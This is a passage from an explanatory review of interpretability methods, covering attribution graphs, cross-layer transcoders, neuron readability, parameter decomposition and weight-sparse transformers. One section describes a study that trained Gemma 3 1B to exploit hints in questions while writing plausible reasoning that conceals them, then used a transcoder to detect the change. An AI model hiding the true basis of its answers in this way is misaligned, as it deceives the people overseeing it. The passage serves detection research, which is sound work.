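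For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured the change in every later feature. They then ranked pairs of features by influence in the graph and by measured effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the graphs help predict which features affect which others. But the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and it may have included direct connections for which agreement was nearly certain.

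*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a larger test, with 36,000 interventions in 300 conversations, on graphs built from SAE features instead of a replacement model. Edge strengths agreed substantially with the measured effects, although less so in longer conversations. The test used only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it doesn't show how reliable the weaker ones are.

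Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change to it and to the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the change spread. The changes included altering an earlier feature and adding a random vector to the residual stream. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

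These two figures are consistent. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the normalised error is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, even with the best possible scaling. So after one layer, most of the error comes from the direction of the effect and very little from its size. Over more layers, the direction got gradually worse and the size became badly wrong. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales its vectors after a change and the local replacement model doesn't.

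Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, although they had better reconstruction scores. This agrees with the Jacobian results for single layers.

CLTs compare better with PLTs than the XOR example might suggest. The two scored broadly the same on direction. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but the errors of the largest PLTs then grew slightly faster, perhaps because their effects had to pass through more transcoders. If CLTs routinely skipped important steps that PLTs kept, the difference should have been larger. But the test averages over many changes, so it could miss a serious error in a particular circuit.

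Many interventions in the Haiku study succeeded despite the steep decline with depth, partly because they were an easier test. The team usually changed a whole group of features at once and checked only the direction of the effect. They also tried intervening at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

They also often had to make the changes very strong. In the acronym example, reversing the activation of the "say _A" feature barely affected the model's preference for "DAG". The effect appeared when they set the feature to minus five times its normal value. They think this is because a feature often captures only part of its mechanism, so removing it leaves the rest in place. Such results support the claim that a group of features promotes a certain word much more strongly than they support the exact sequence of steps in a graph.

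### Shorter paths and missing steps

The clearest example of readability conflicting with faithfulness is Ameisen and colleagues' capital-city analogies, where the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The 18-layer model completes one of the prompts, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", with "Denmark".

Some of the steps the CLT removes are repetition, such as the long chain of Copenhagen features mentioned earlier. In many transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows with every layer, and information that isn't reinforced becomes too small relative to the rest to have much effect. A model may therefore strengthen "Copenhagen" repeatedly to keep it available. If the PLTs lack one feature in such a chain, a researcher can't trace the path any further back, and a CLT reduces this risk.

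Besides repetition, the PLT graph shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does the same thing, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt. They let features write to later layers, which made the graph easier to read but may also have removed part of the mechanism.

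Lange and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish the two possibilities. A researcher would block the signal that passes from one layer to the next in the original model, while leaving both layers' direct contributions in place. If the layers only add to the same concept independently, the behaviour should persist, and a single CLT feature would be a fair summary. If a later layer depends on the earlier result, as in the XOR network, the behaviour should break down. Blocking the signal is easy in the XOR network because every value has its own place in the residual stream. In a language model, where concepts overlap, the researcher would first have to find the signal that carries "Copenhagen" between layers, then block it without disturbing anything else.

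## What have surrogates revealed about original networks, and are they needed?

Replacement models are most convincing as a reverse-engineering tool when researchers use them only to form a hypothesis, then test it on the original network. If the test succeeds, the finding no longer depends entirely on how faithful the replacement model is. The Dallas example from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a later study of planning both follow this procedure.

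### The Texas step in Haiku

In the attribution graph for the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues found two branches that meet at a group of features promoting "Austin". One runs from Dallas through Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.

The team then suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for capitals in general largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. General damage to the network would probably have weakened both branches, so this separation supports the graph more strongly than a wrong answer alone would. The team also chose its labels and groups before measuring any effects, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

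To make Haiku answer "Sacramento", the team first found California features by running the same analysis on a question about Oakland, which produced a matching graph with California in place of Texas. They then activated those features during the Dallas question while suppressing the Texas ones. Swaps to places that were not US states needed a stronger change.

Some of the effects on other features were bound to occur because of how researchers intervene on the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the changes in Haiku's answers as the most important check. Those changes are good evidence that Haiku represents the state internally and uses it to choose the capital, but they don't rule out that Haiku also uses the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

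### Planning a rhyme

The same study looked at how Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The team had expected Haiku to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

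Changing these features in Haiku strongly affected which word ended the line, but only when the team made the change at the line break. The researchers had expected something else, so they are less likely to have read this result into the graph. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the CLT lacks features for some of the words Haiku plans.

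### Planning across model sizes

In April 2026, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen followed this up in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which studies the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had often inferred that a model was planning if they could predict a later word from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this isn't enough evidence, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later outputs but doesn't need to plan them.

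They therefore require an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept later, with at least one other token in between.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin". If removing this representation stops the model from outputting "Austin" after "is", the first condition holds. The second probably doesn't, because the model could predict "is" without representing which city is the capital.

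In their main test, the earlier word does depend on the later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that will produce "accountant" should first produce "an". All five models usually produced "a" when it was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always produced "a".

The researchers used transcoders for each MLP and found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features promoting "an". They then searched for such planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

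Setting these features to zero in prompts that a model had completed correctly made it choose "an" less often. Multiplying them by five in prompts that a model had got wrong made it choose "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", which the models favour anyway. Boosting random features didn't help.

Much of the "accountant" features' influence on "an" passes through other features, probably including those that promote "an", rather than acting directly. The researchers tested this by changing these planning features while holding all the other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker. A separate test is useful because a graph can get this kind of indirect step wrong, but this test still relies on the transcoders to define the features it holds fixed.

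Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. They found planning there too, and the model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog" as one unit.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models provide the best argument for examining a model's internals. They have planning features, and boosting these features improves their answers. But they often fail the "an" test, so someone who saw only their answers might conclude that they can't plan. Far fewer planning features are active when they fail than when they succeed.

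The poetry result did not carry over to Qwen3. The researchers gave the models 985 opening lines, and the larger ones produced a rhyme more than half the time. Their circuits tracked the rhyme and when the line was about to end, but the models seldom chose earlier words to prepare for the last one. When the researchers steered the models towards a planned word in ordinary prose, they found some planning, which increased with model size.

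### How often the method gives insight

The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Interventions can confirm that a path in the graph matters to Haiku's answer, but they can't reveal paths missing from the graph.

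Surrogates can also be checked against a mechanism that researchers already know. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (June 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a CLT with 589,824 features, 79 of them active per token, on GPT-2 small. It used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, other researchers had traced this ability to particular MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

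The CLT did find relevant features without anyone specifying them in advance. One was active just before the larger numbers in texts about dates, including a date in Roman numerals. Others responded to whether a number was odd or even, which surprised the team.

But individual features did not behave like the known neurons, whose effects shift with the starting year. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another worked only for starting years between 06 and 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.

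If other features cover the remaining years in the same way, the CLT has divided one general comparison into many narrow cases. That would resemble the separate addition cases that transcoders learned in Anthropic's research. The evidence is limited, though, because Goodfire selected its features from a graph for one year, 1711, whereas the 2023 researchers selected neurons using many prompts. Each feature also shows only its own contribution, and several together might add up to the general rule. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that CLTs can find relevant parts of a computation than that they can recover how the original network divides that computation.

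### Using a poor fit to find changes

A surrogate's errors can also be informative. In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar used a CLT to look for changes in a model after further training. They first trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The resulting model scored 98% with hints and 38% without them.

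They then applied a CLT from Gemma Scope 2, trained on the original Gemma, to the new model, reasoning that it would fit badly wherever the extra training had added new computation. The error increased mostly in layers 20 to 23. Two of the CLT's features were also active on every test prompt in the new model and on none in the original, which makes them candidates for part of the hiding mechanism.

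For this purpose, the CLT only has to fit the original consistently enough for a change to stand out, even if it describes Gemma's mechanisms incorrectly. But a poor fit can have several causes. If training changed an early layer, the CLT's error could also rise at later layers that hadn't changed, because they would receive unfamiliar inputs.

Harmless changes to an answer's format can also raise the error. Singhal and Kumar found that only about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints, and their CLT could not separate this part from the rest. They also found a correlation of 0.971 between the error patterns for correct and incorrect hints, and concluded that the model hides hints regardless of their content. This conclusion seems too strong. If most of the change has nothing to do with hints, the two patterns would be very similar whatever the hiding mechanism did.

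Someone with access to both models could also compare their activations directly, without a CLT. The CLT adds features that people can label, which are valuable mainly if the model's own neurons are hard to read. In 2026, several researchers challenged the assumption that neurons are hard to read.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits need learned features at all. They used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the verb has to agree with the right noun. For each sentence, they measured how much Llama 3.1 8B preferred the correct form of the verb to the incorrect one. They then kept only a small set of units active, fixed all the others at their average values, and calculated how much of the preference remained:

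share retained = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the difference between the two verbs' logits. The subscripts refer to runs with only the circuit active, with every unit at its average, and with the full model. If the three differences were 4.6, 1 and 5, for example, the circuit would retain (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 90%, of the preference. The team also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's units, to check that the rest of the model couldn't do the task alone.

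Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons of this kind. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier work treating the individual numbers in the MLP's final output vector as neurons. They instead used the numbers inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear function. The function acts on each of these separately, unlike the numbers in the output vector, so there is some reason to expect them to have separate roles. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

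They also changed how they chose the units. The usual method averages gradients over several points between two inputs, which can be noisy in a deep network. Their method freezes attention, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function for a given input, so a single backward pass gives every neuron's contribution. This resembles building a local replacement model, but without any trained features or error nodes. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough to retain nearly all of the preference, roughly as many units as were needed with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

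The team then repeated the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the Haiku study: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of each group altered Llama's top answer as expected, except for the "state" group, which had no effect on it. In most of 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

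This result makes the Haiku finding more credible, because it shows a similar Texas step in a different model using a different method. It also weakens the argument that researchers needed a CLT to find that step. But the researchers already knew from the Haiku study which groups to expect, and they selected the 23 neurons by hand. It is unclear whether they would have recognised the same structure in 257 neurons without that guidance.

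The experiments on verbs compare neurons with SAE features, not with transcoders or CLTs, so they don't show that neurons beat the surrogates used in attribution graphs. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They suggest grouping the neurons and improving the automatic descriptions. Grouping and description are problems for feature graphs too.

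### Are the neurons already readable?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that most neurons in modern language models have a recognisable function. He had helped to establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now argues that researchers misread the evidence.

One of the best-known examples was a neuron in an early image model, InceptionV1, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. After re-examining it, Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If so, the V-shape description accounts for the neuron's response to cats and cars and also predicts its response to new pictures.

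Cammarata attributes many other apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One language neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its examples were unrelated, although each step followed from the one before.

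He also changed InceptionV1's architecture, using standard improvements that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This suggests that overcrowding wasn't the main reason the original's neurons were hard to interpret, although the evidence comes from an image model.

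Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can have a positive or negative activation, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job.

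The dispute centres on that second choice. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has since sampled 500 neurons from the same model and found one main meaning in about 70%. Because the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the essay important work but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison.

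Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron may have a clear meaning by itself but contribute to something quite different in combination with another.

Other critics doubt that the result helps much with the larger problem. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work internally. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's numbers, since labelling individual neurons is only the first step towards explaining how millions of them interact.

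### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives the argument firmer support. Its subject is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

To test whether weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero in each forward pass. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%, so a person could ignore most of a neuron's weaker and less meaningful responses without losing much of what the model does.

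The team next examined what the strong activations do. The texts that activate a neuron can look varied even if the network uses the neuron in the same way each time. The team therefore traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later parts of the network used its output, then grouped the cases with similar connections. Most neurons had either one group or a main group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

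Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used them to tell texts that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description. Using these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron caused, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
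- A model wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with a neuron's subject. Telling "Titanic" from other shipwrecks would be much harder than telling it from a recipe. The simulation is more demanding because it has to get the strength of each activation right as well as the topic. It also shows how much is still unexplained, since 27% of the repairable damage remained even for strong activations.

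The choice of text may matter as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are useful mainly if they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing neurons on nonsense text, malicious prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Learned features would need the same tests, because surrogates also have trouble outside their training data.

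### A smaller share of more neurons

A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models. For each one, the group found how many neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, the share of neurons fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose:

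| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's 92.2% figure excludes part of the model. One expert in each layer processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it unchanged. Counting the neurons in these experts raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same loss.

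In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens and so limits the kinds of text its neurons can respond to. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and suspects that model's router works differently.

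This is consistent with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which the group plans to test separately. But it shows that readable neurons wouldn't necessarily make a readable model. Explaining everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token would still mean considering hundreds of thousands of activations.

CLTs need far fewer units. The one that Zhuo and colleagues trained for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had 360 active features per token, only about 1% of the number of neurons that even the smallest Qwen3 model needs. But this comparison favors CLTs, because the neuron counts are for a loss increase of only 2.9%, while a CLT with a few hundred active features leaves a substantial part of the MLPs' output unexplained.

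### Splitting the original's weights

Parameter decomposition is another way to study the original network without training a substitute for its layers. It splits the network's weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to the original matrices. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* by Bushnaq and colleagues, which Goodfire published in June 2025, describes one such method.

If W is one of the network's matrices, the aim is to write

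W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

where each piece reads one pattern from its input and writes one vector to its output. Many different sets of pieces add up to W. Training therefore looks for a set in which only a few pieces matter on any given input, so that removing the others barely changes the network's output.

A small matrix is enough to show what this involves. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One way to split it is by row, which corresponds to treating each neuron as a separate piece. Another is to use these two pieces:

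- P₁, with both rows equal to (1.5, 1.5)
- P₂, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

Both splits add up exactly to W. If the input is (1, 1), the output is (3, 3), which P₁ produces alone, while the split by row needs both rows. If the input is (2, −1), the output is (3, 0), which the first row produces alone, while the other split needs both P₁ and P₂.

The better way to split the network's weights therefore depends on which inputs it usually receives, so the result, as with a transcoder, depends on the training text and on how researchers measure simplicity. But the pieces come from the original network's weights, and as long as they add up to those weights, the full set behaves exactly like the original on every input, including unfamiliar ones. Errors can arise only when someone uses just a few of the pieces to explain an answer.

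### What a surrogate has to beat

If neurons or pieces of the original's weights are readable, a surrogate has to explain something better than reading them directly does. Arora and colleagues point out that the original CLT study never made the most direct comparison, which was to trace circuits with the same method using neurons instead of CLT features. It tested only neurons whose weak activations had been set to zero.

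One of the main arguments for transcoders, that fixed weights connect their features, also loses force. If the neurons themselves are the units, fixed weights connect them too. An earlier neuron writes a fixed vector, a later one reads a fixed pattern, and the dot product of the two doesn't depend on the prompt. (Neurons in many recent models read two patterns instead of one, so there are two such numbers.)

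Both approaches depend on accurate descriptions, and a wrong label is as misleading for a feature as for a neuron. A surrogate's units may also fail to reproduce the original network's computation, so using a surrogate is justified only if it makes the explanation substantially shorter or clearer, for instance by combining many neurons that only make sense together.

A fair test would use the same model, prompts and number of units for both methods, then ask people to predict what happens when someone changes the original model. If the surrogate led to better predictions, it would be worth using despite its reconstruction errors, even if every neuron in the original had a clear meaning. Otherwise, researchers could skip training it.

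## Can a network trained to be readable explain an ordinary one?

The methods so far start with a finished network and either look for readable parts in it or imitate its layers. Researchers can also train a new network whose parts are easy to read, then test whether an ordinary network works the same way. The best-known attempt uses weight-sparse transformers, which a six-person OpenAI team led by Leo Gao introduced in November 2025.

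### Removing most of the connections

A transcoder's features are sparsely active, but each can read from and write to every number in the residual stream. A weight-sparse transformer has sparse connections instead. In an ordinary transformer with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, every MLP neuron has 2,048 input weights. If only 1 in 100 is nonzero, the neuron reads about 20 numbers. With so few connections, the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

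Leo Gao's team trained sparse networks to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and removed weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One requires the model to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another requires it to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the team pruned the model to find the smallest part that could still do it.

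Pruning uses an optimiser to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss low. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a block reads or writes one number of the residual stream. A node that is turned off is fixed at its average value over the training text. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

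When a sparse and a dense model predicted Python equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, measured in edges (nonzero weights between nodes). Some of this advantage follows from the measure, because almost all of a dense model's weights are nonzero. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks. Performance collapsed when the team removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

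### Closing a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, so a person can follow all of it. It works in two steps.

Two neurons in the first MLP process the opening quotation mark. One fires on both single and double quotes, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign shows which type of quote was used.

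Later, an attention head has to bring this information to the end of the string. It uses the detector as its key and the type as its value, and its query is practically constant. With made-up round numbers, the head sees:

| Token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The opening quote has the highest key, so the head attends to it and copies its value. A positive result promotes a closing double quote, and a negative one promotes a single quote.

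Unlike an attribution graph with frozen attention, this circuit includes the reason the head attends where it does. It still describes only one task. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team also looked at how the nodes behave on all kinds of Python code and found that only some keep the same meaning.

### A prediction about dense models

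A more complicated circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head responds only if the average is high enough.

Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets because the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10 tokens. We can therefore predict from this circuit that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

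The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Leo Gao's team had worked out the weakness from a sparse model, so the readable network led to a correct prediction about ordinary networks without imitating them. This doesn't prove that the dense models also average their brackets, because other ways of tracking depth could also get weaker over long distances. The team also reports that the same tokens tend to be hard for sparse and dense models to predict, which is another sign of similarity.

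### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of the problem is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its dense matrix units, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits.

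Leo Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to interpret, but they could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open difficulty.

Gao doesn't regard the work mainly as interpretable-by-design research either. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. Using this work to understand the dense models that people use requires connecting them to the sparse ones.

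### Building a bridge

The team starts with a trained dense model and trains a weight-sparse model with the same number of layers alongside it. Learned mappings called bridges connect the two models, with one before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

The training loss has four parts:

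L = L_text + L_translation + L_dense→sparse + L_sparse→dense

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, so the sparse model still has to learn Python. L_translation is the squared error of the encoders and decoders, after normalisation.

The last two parts come from hybrid runs. In a dense→sparse run, the dense model processes the text up to some block, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining blocks. In a sparse→dense run, the sparse model runs the earlier blocks and the dense model runs the rest. Training minimizes the KL divergence between each hybrid's output and the dense model's own output.

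Ideally, training would cover every possible mixture of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer transformer has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸, or 256, mixtures. The team used only the mixtures that switch models once, which leaves 16, because there are eight places to switch and two directions.

These losses tie the models together at every block, which makes it harder for the sparse model to compute an answer several layers before the dense one does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this kind of shortcut in cross-layer transcoders. Bridges also cover attention, which most replacement models leave unchanged. But within each block, the sparse model can still get from one state to the next differently from the dense one.

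### Steering the dense model

To test the bridges, the team changed one node in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The change to the dense activations is

Δh = s · (a′ − a) · g

where a is the node's present value, a′ is its value on the opposite version of the prompt, g is the bridge's vector for that node, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. For example, if a node is 2 inside double quotes and −2 inside single quotes, the difference is −4. With g = (0.1, 0.3) and full strength, the bridge adds (−0.4, −1.2) to the dense model.

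In the first experiment, the team used a prompt containing a double-quoted string and pushed a node for the type of quotation mark towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The second used a node that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. On a prompt ending in "return True", the team moved the node towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon instead of starting a new line, but the effect was weaker.

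Both results show that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that affects the intended choice. They are much weaker evidence of how the dense model computes that choice. A dense model could store the type of quotation mark along this direction and still use a different circuit to read it. The team picked the two nodes by hand and described the work as preliminary.

A bridged model belongs to both research programmes. It is a designed network because it can complete Python by itself and a person can read the weights that produce its answers. It is also a surrogate because it is trained to imitate a particular dense model. These roles can conflict if the dense model relies on many overlapping connections, since a network with few connections may have to become harder to read or worse at Python to imitate it.

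Leo Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed by training a bridged model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. It would then have to explain only a small part of what a large model does.

### Starting from the original's weights

A cheaper option is to keep the dense model and rewrite its weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

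W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few numbers and writes to a few others. The team rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way, then adjusted the remaining nonzero values with further training. The rewritten model had a prediction loss of 3.44 and needed about 21 million tokens of text. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens.

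The rewritten model in this comparison kept about a third of the dense original's weights, so it was much less sparse than Leo Gao's sparsest models. Its further training rewarded predicting text correctly instead of agreeing with GPT-2, so its mechanisms may have drifted from GPT-2's. Such drift can be large. When *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made GPT-2's attention sparse, the new circuits overlapped the old ones by only about 40% to 50%.

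### Circuits that pruning invents

A sparse model's circuit must describe the sparse model correctly before it can explain a dense one. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) reports that such circuits often don't. Drori trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and replicated the main OpenAI result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, this held for only two of the three sparse models.

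He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task that no model should have learned. In the real task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and a similar sentence about Leo with "he". In the nonsense task, the correct continuation is "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

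The model contained no ready-made circuit for this task. Choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training, and with enough nodes to choose from, the optimiser can build a new function from existing ones.

Drori found the same problem on sensible tasks. To choose the pronoun, the full model used an attention head that attended to the earlier name. In the pruned circuit, that head attended equally to every token, which worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One activated positively on men's names in the full model but negatively on women's names in the pruned one.

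His clearest example uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. But if the two people always have different genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori pruned on such sentences only, then tested the circuits on sentences with two men or two women:

| Sentence | Correct pronoun | Shortcut's answer |
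|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | her |

The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. Someone who read one of these circuits would have learned a rule the full model doesn't follow.

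Normalisation may be part of the reason. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 unit towards the right word, and the whole residual stream has a length of 50. The right word's share is 10/50, or 0.2. If pruning keeps two of these nodes and shrinks the stream to a length of 5, the share rises to 2/5, or 0.4, so two nodes seem enough to replace ten. When Drori held the normalisation at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. This helped a larger model's circuits generalise but made a smaller model's circuits worse.

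### What the criticism covers

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm. A weight-sparse model may still be easier to understand than a dense one, even if this method of extracting its circuits is unreliable.

He also departed from OpenAI's method by setting discarded nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this produced smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they required about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Leo Gao's team had spent about a day on each circuit it explained in detail, with separate experiments to check what the nodes do. The bracket circuit has even better support, because it correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model.

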